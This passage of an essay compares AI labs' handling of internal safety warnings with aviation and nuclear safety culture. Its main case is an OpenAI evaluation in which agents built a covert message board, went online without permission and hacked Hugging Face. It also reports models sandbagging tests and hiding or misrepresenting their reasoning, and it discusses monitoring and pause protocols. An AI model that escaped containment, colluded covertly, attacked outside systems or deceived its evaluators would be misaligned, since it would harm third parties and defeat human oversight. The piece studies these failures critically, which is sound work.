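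This objection is strong but not decisive, because aviation's limits are also partly conventions. The FAA, for example, does not name a height by which an approach should be stable. A lab could choose a test score, publish it and treat it as binding. Keeping to that limit would become difficult if models repeatedly exceeded it without visible harm. Pilots land from most unstable approaches because they have stopped believing that the limit marks real danger, and AI researchers might come to feel the same.

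Some limits are also relative, because several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors' models can already do. If each lab relaxes its rules to match the others, the limits loosen across the industry.

### Few routines and slow feedback

Safety cultures usually grow around repeated tasks. Manheim observed that checklists and drills address dangers people face today, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and would mostly harm outsiders. Unlike a pilot, who may die in a crash after ignoring a warning, an AI researcher who ignores one may never learn that it was right.

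*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* raises the same difficulty. Aircraft carriers and nuclear plants repeat roughly the same operations, and mistakes tend to show quickly. The essay's author thought that habits such as tracking failures and auditing one's own practices would probably transfer, but had doubts about deference to expertise. The person who knows most about building a powerful model may know little about how it could be misused or escape control, and so may be the wrong expert for a lab to defer to.

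The author suggested that designing new aircraft might be a better comparison than flying them. In the debate that followed, another contributor proposed chip-making and self-driving cars. Companies in those fields often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible. They also release in stages. A self-driving car, for example, may at first drive only in certain districts and weather. This is closer to how labs work, and because the testers succeed by finding faults, it doesn't depend on junior staff having the courage to speak up.

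Labs can also create routines for testing their safeguards. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the closed systems in which it trains them. Like a fire drill, this gives staff practice with a danger before it arrives, and they learn at once if a barrier fails.

Nuclear plants have slow, hidden hazards too. At Davis-Besse, the operators' right to shut down the reactor didn't help against corrosion they could not see. The objection therefore doesn't show that AI is unlike nuclear power, but it does show that labs should pay most attention to connecting small signs that different people have noticed, which is the part of nuclear safety that has worked least well.

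Unlike corrosion, an AI model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the result falsely reassuring. This complicates the rule that operators should believe their instruments unless they can show that one is wrong. Independent reviewers would face the same problem if they only repeated the company's tests.

### Racing

Airlines compete hard, but an airline gains little by being the first to skip a safety check. Manheim argued that airlines and nuclear operators will stop everything for a safety problem, and that AI companies had not put safety ahead of profit in the same way. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind its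 competitors, and wants all labs to prove their safeguards before passing agreed limits. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be.

INPO could use peer pressure partly because an accident at one nuclear company would hurt them all, and the same may be true of AI labs. But the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they had little to lose by helping one another, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. INPO also needed the NRC's backing, which is a good reason to doubt that peer pressure would work among labs without a regulator.

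### Whether a culture can be installed

Kroll and colleagues, who include a researcher at Google, warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. A culture may make it acceptable for a junior to overrule a senior, but the junior's success depends on the organisation having already decided to accept the resulting loss. Permission to speak changes little if managers reopen that decision each time.

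They are equally wary of official critics. In experiments, someone told to play devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent isn't sincere. A real critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Without these, an official critic may only make a bad process look careful. OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's scaling officer have information and some influence, but their independence is less clear.

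The forum essay raises a related worry about time. After reading about a hospital that spent years changing its habits, the author argued that a lab expecting to build dangerous systems soon should already have begun, and spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at three labs were not giving this more weight. The hospital's figures are too doubtful to set a timetable, but nobody has found a quick method. The author saw promise in a later development, Anthropic's safety levels, which seemed to borrow from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but could not decide whether the policy would constrain the company or was mostly for show. Anthropic has since removed the policy's promise to pause, which was one of its constraints.

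Kroll and colleagues see some hope for software companies in site reliability engineering, the discipline that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget. If a company decides that a service should work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can usually overrule them, but the company's customs make this embarrassing and require a written review afterwards.

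This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks programmers will never accept a limit. It is a weaker answer to the problem of hidden feedback, because customers notice an outage within seconds and the company loses money until it ends. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss worries about catastrophes from future AI as a distraction, so they do not try to describe an error budget for such a risk.

A lab could still copy the most useful part, which is that leaders commit themselves before they know what they will have to give up to keep their word. For instance, it could decide not to release any model while more than a set number of serious alerts or written objections remain unanswered. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer could point to it without having to convince anyone that the model is dangerous.

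## What happened when people inside AI labs raised concerns

OpenAI's rule about pausing work when an alert has not been cleared followed an incident in which staff had several warnings but let the work continue. The company has since published an account of those warnings, which is probably the most detailed public record of how an AI lab has handled warnings.

### Before the Hugging Face attack

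In early summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and how some later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

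The first sign came in late May, during earlier training runs, when an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board and also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's account does not identify the team or whom it told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

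The agents' activity continued, and late on 4 July it made the server unavailable. Responders investigated the next day, found that the server had been seriously compromised, and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

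Agents were back on the internet within a day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after another internal alert, on 19 July, prompted an investigation.

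OpenAI published a blog post and the technical report on the same day in August. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have". By writing "should have", OpenAI conceded that staff already had enough information to act.

### Voice, listening or routing

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, so the three warnings did not all go wrong in the same way.

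The decision on 27 June looks like a failure of listening. The warning came from software, so nobody needed courage to raise it, and the staff who received it investigated before deciding that the evaluation could go on. In Pandolfo and her colleagues' terms, they probably declined the concern, but it was not mistaken. The staff may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test that asks models to attack software. But they seem to have asked whether they had to stop, whereas under the NRC's principle they would have asked whether anyone could show that it was safe to continue. Pausing the test would have meant losing some time and computing power.

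The problem on 5 July was getting warnings to people who could understand and act on them. Responders had known about the message board for eight days, and another team had seen it in May, but the leaders in charge had not connected these facts. They saw a compromised server and repaired it, much as managers at Davis-Besse kept having the air coolers cleaned. No leader had to overrule an objection before the evaluations restarted, because the facts that might have prompted one were known elsewhere in the company.

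OpenAI has not published enough to classify the May sighting. The team may have told nobody, told a manager who did nothing, or told a department that thought it was another department's responsibility. The last is quite plausible, since OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

The largest failure therefore seems to have been in how concerns were passed on, with one bad judgment along the way. Training junior staff to be more assertive would not have helped, because the team in May did speak up.

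However, almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation in which no manager dismissed a colleague's concerns. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. All three warnings came before that period. Báo Mới's *Bí mật đằng sau việc OpenAI sa thải ba nhà nghiên cứu*, a Vietnamese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much access outsiders should have.

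### The new rules on escalation and stopping

In its technical report, OpenAI promised a protocol for misbehaving models as part of its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol's main provisions match the points where the warnings got lost.

| What happened | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|
| A team saw the message board in May, and no response followed | Assess and escalate sightings by employees as well as automated alerts, using triggers based on severity |
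| On-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | Expect responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| Leaders on 5 July did not know what others had seen | Specify which safety, security and other teams must take part in a response |
| Evaluations resumed on 7 July | Specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it |

Under the new 30-minute pause rule, OpenAI would have expected the staff to pause on 27 June, because they had established that the alert was real and could not have called it a false positive. The rule removes the discretion they used badly, since they would not have needed to understand how dangerous the agents were before pausing.

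But it would have done so only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. In August OpenAI was still working out the triggers for each level of severity, so an alert about odd network activity might have fallen into a lower category, and the on-call staff would again have had to use their judgment. An employee's sighting now goes through the escalation process too, but without the same published deadline.

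OpenAI has also been working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, and ultimately wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. Automatic shutdowns would remove the social difficulty of stopping a colleague's work. According to Inc. Russia, the company reported on 18 November that it had introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff watch the jobs its models are running and halt them quickly. OpenAI has not shown how often staff use the power, or how many of the pauses prove unnecessary.

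OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would improve on what happened on 19 July, but the 27 June alert had given staff two weeks' warning. An earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it is ready to stop the run, so the rules on who must pause a run and who may restart it probably matter more than the extra monitoring.

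### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported a reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies the report. TNW repeated it in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and later conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

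Much of the disagreement is about what to call the change. In both accounts, senior staff handle separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company but moved to work on self-improving AI systems.

TNW makes a reasonable case for each reading. Specialists who work alongside engineers may notice problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But a central team visibly holds overall responsibility, so staff and outsiders know whom to hold to account.

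The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the second argument. It involved cybersecurity, model training and unplanned cooperation between agents, and no single group connected the three. Dividing the work by subject could make connecting them harder, unless Jain's office does it. TNW also notes that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model only days later, so somebody could still hold back a model, whatever happened to the team.

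### Testers' unease and test results

OpenAI had overruled its testers in an earlier, less dangerous case. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers told colleagues that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the update's scores on the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

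In its own account of the episode, OpenAI said it had weighed the testers' impressions against the metrics and made the wrong call. The people deciding had heard the testers' concerns but gave more weight to the numbers. Boisjoly had the same trouble when NASA's managers asked him to quantify the risk from cold seals. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so good scores revealed little about the problem that bothered the testers. A manager with no technical training could have asked whether any of the tests measured it. OpenAI promised afterwards that such concerns could block a release even when the metrics were favourable.

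Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

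The researchers had an easier case to make than the GPT-4o testers, because unauthorised actions can be counted in a test, whereas the testers had only an impression. Releasing the model would also have been hard to defend, whatever the researchers said. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. The outcome therefore does not establish that OpenAI had learned to listen.

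OpenAI acted with less publicity after another model, trained for long tasks, caused problems during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Labs ought to use what their staff notice in this way. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it had handled one warning well and missed another within a few months.

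### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response. All three had been outspoken about safety.

The researchers' main concern was that OpenAI might lose the ability to monitor what its models were doing. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and staff can check it for signs of trouble. The researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable but hide more of this reasoning. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such designs, according to Báo Mới.

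The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the investigation began when OpenAI treated a September article about the design of an Astra model as a possible leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings a week later.

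The researchers deny leaking secrets. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR, Balesni says he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

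OpenAI says it dismissed all three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with the outside evaluators. The company's research leaders wrote in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that people at OpenAI debated safety every day. They also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should keep its models open to monitoring. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) points out that the company did not say specifically what the three had done.

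Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reason to guard its designs, and the researchers may have broken a rule. The company may also have enforced the rule more strictly against people who had been arguing with it. To judge this, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had let less critical employees do the same. Wang said the researchers were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed.

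The three wrote to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, saying that the dismissals and the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. The NRC took this kind of fear seriously at the Palisades plant even though an investigator thought the fear was mistaken. By that standard, OpenAI has a problem to fix even if it treated all three fairly. It could have given them written reasons for the dismissals and asked someone independent to confirm that those reasons had nothing to do with their objections.

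The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to withdraw from METR, though it had not done so by the time of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic had agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, but it too excluded its model designs. Outside evaluators at either company may therefore be unable to examine the change that worried the three researchers.

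### Letters, resignations and bargaining power

Other employees have objected as a group or when they resigned. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he led safeguards research. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma found it difficult to ensure that principles really guided actions. Neither resignation is known to have changed a decision.

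In July more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for ways to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. But both companies were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and might have paused without the letter.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replying publicly that "Jacob is correct here". A first officer who publicly endorsed a colleague's attack on their airline would probably not be flying the next morning. In The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’*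 (2026), one Anthropic employee says Coxon had only made public what staff already said in a group chat.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had less to gain from his warning than most people in the industry. That makes it less likely that he was exaggerating AI's power in order to raise the company's value, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

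Four days after he resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Altman soon agreed. Earlier that week, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Six people told The Irish Times that employees had been urging top executives to pause. The timing suggests pressure from staff mattered, but Amodei had been warning about AI for years.

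Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that executives listen to researchers because the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies instead followed from how fast the technology was advancing. Curi's sources said executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI.

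If her account is right, the authority gradient at these labs is sometimes close to inverted, at least for the most sought-after scientists. One person close to the Trump administration complained to her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. But the dismissals came the day before her article appeared, and she took them as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Bargaining power also varies between employees, and an on-call engineer who doubts whether a test should continue at night may have none.

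A public letter is also a blunt way to challenge a leader. It can put pressure on a company to slow down in general, but it comes too late to stop a particular evaluation and does not oblige anyone to answer a particular technical point.

### What staff told Axios in November

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would put profit first.

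The staff did not agree on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

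Mills did not name her sources, which protects them from retaliation but makes it impossible to judge how well they represent their colleagues. Some may not work at the labs, since she described them only as familiar with the debates. Worried people also have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied ones. Outsiders cannot test the central claim because the models are secret. The companies' replies are no easier to check, and both companies have investors to reassure.

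Members of Congress responded by calling for more oversight. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Sworn testimony would be better evidence than anonymous quotations if witnesses could describe what they had seen without losing their jobs.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

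The public record is much thinner for the other three labs. The Irish Times reported that staff at Google DeepMind met after the Hugging Face incident to discuss what to do, and that researchers at Google and Meta followed Coxon's resignation closely. Demis Hassabis supported the call for a slower pace. Meta's senior researchers were among those who signed the July letter, and the company has disclosed that its models also hacked real systems during testing. But none of these accounts traces a particular objection from the person who raised it to the person who decided how to respond.

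There is even less evidence about xAI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentions a series of departures in February, but departures alone do not show that any of those who left had raised a safety concern.

Ranking the labs on this basis would be a mistake. OpenAI's failures are the best documented partly because it published a report on them and because its researchers talk to journalists. Another lab could look untroubled from outside because its staff are afraid to speak. It could also look that way because a manager stops a run the same day a researcher points out a problem, which leaves neither of them any reason to call a reporter.
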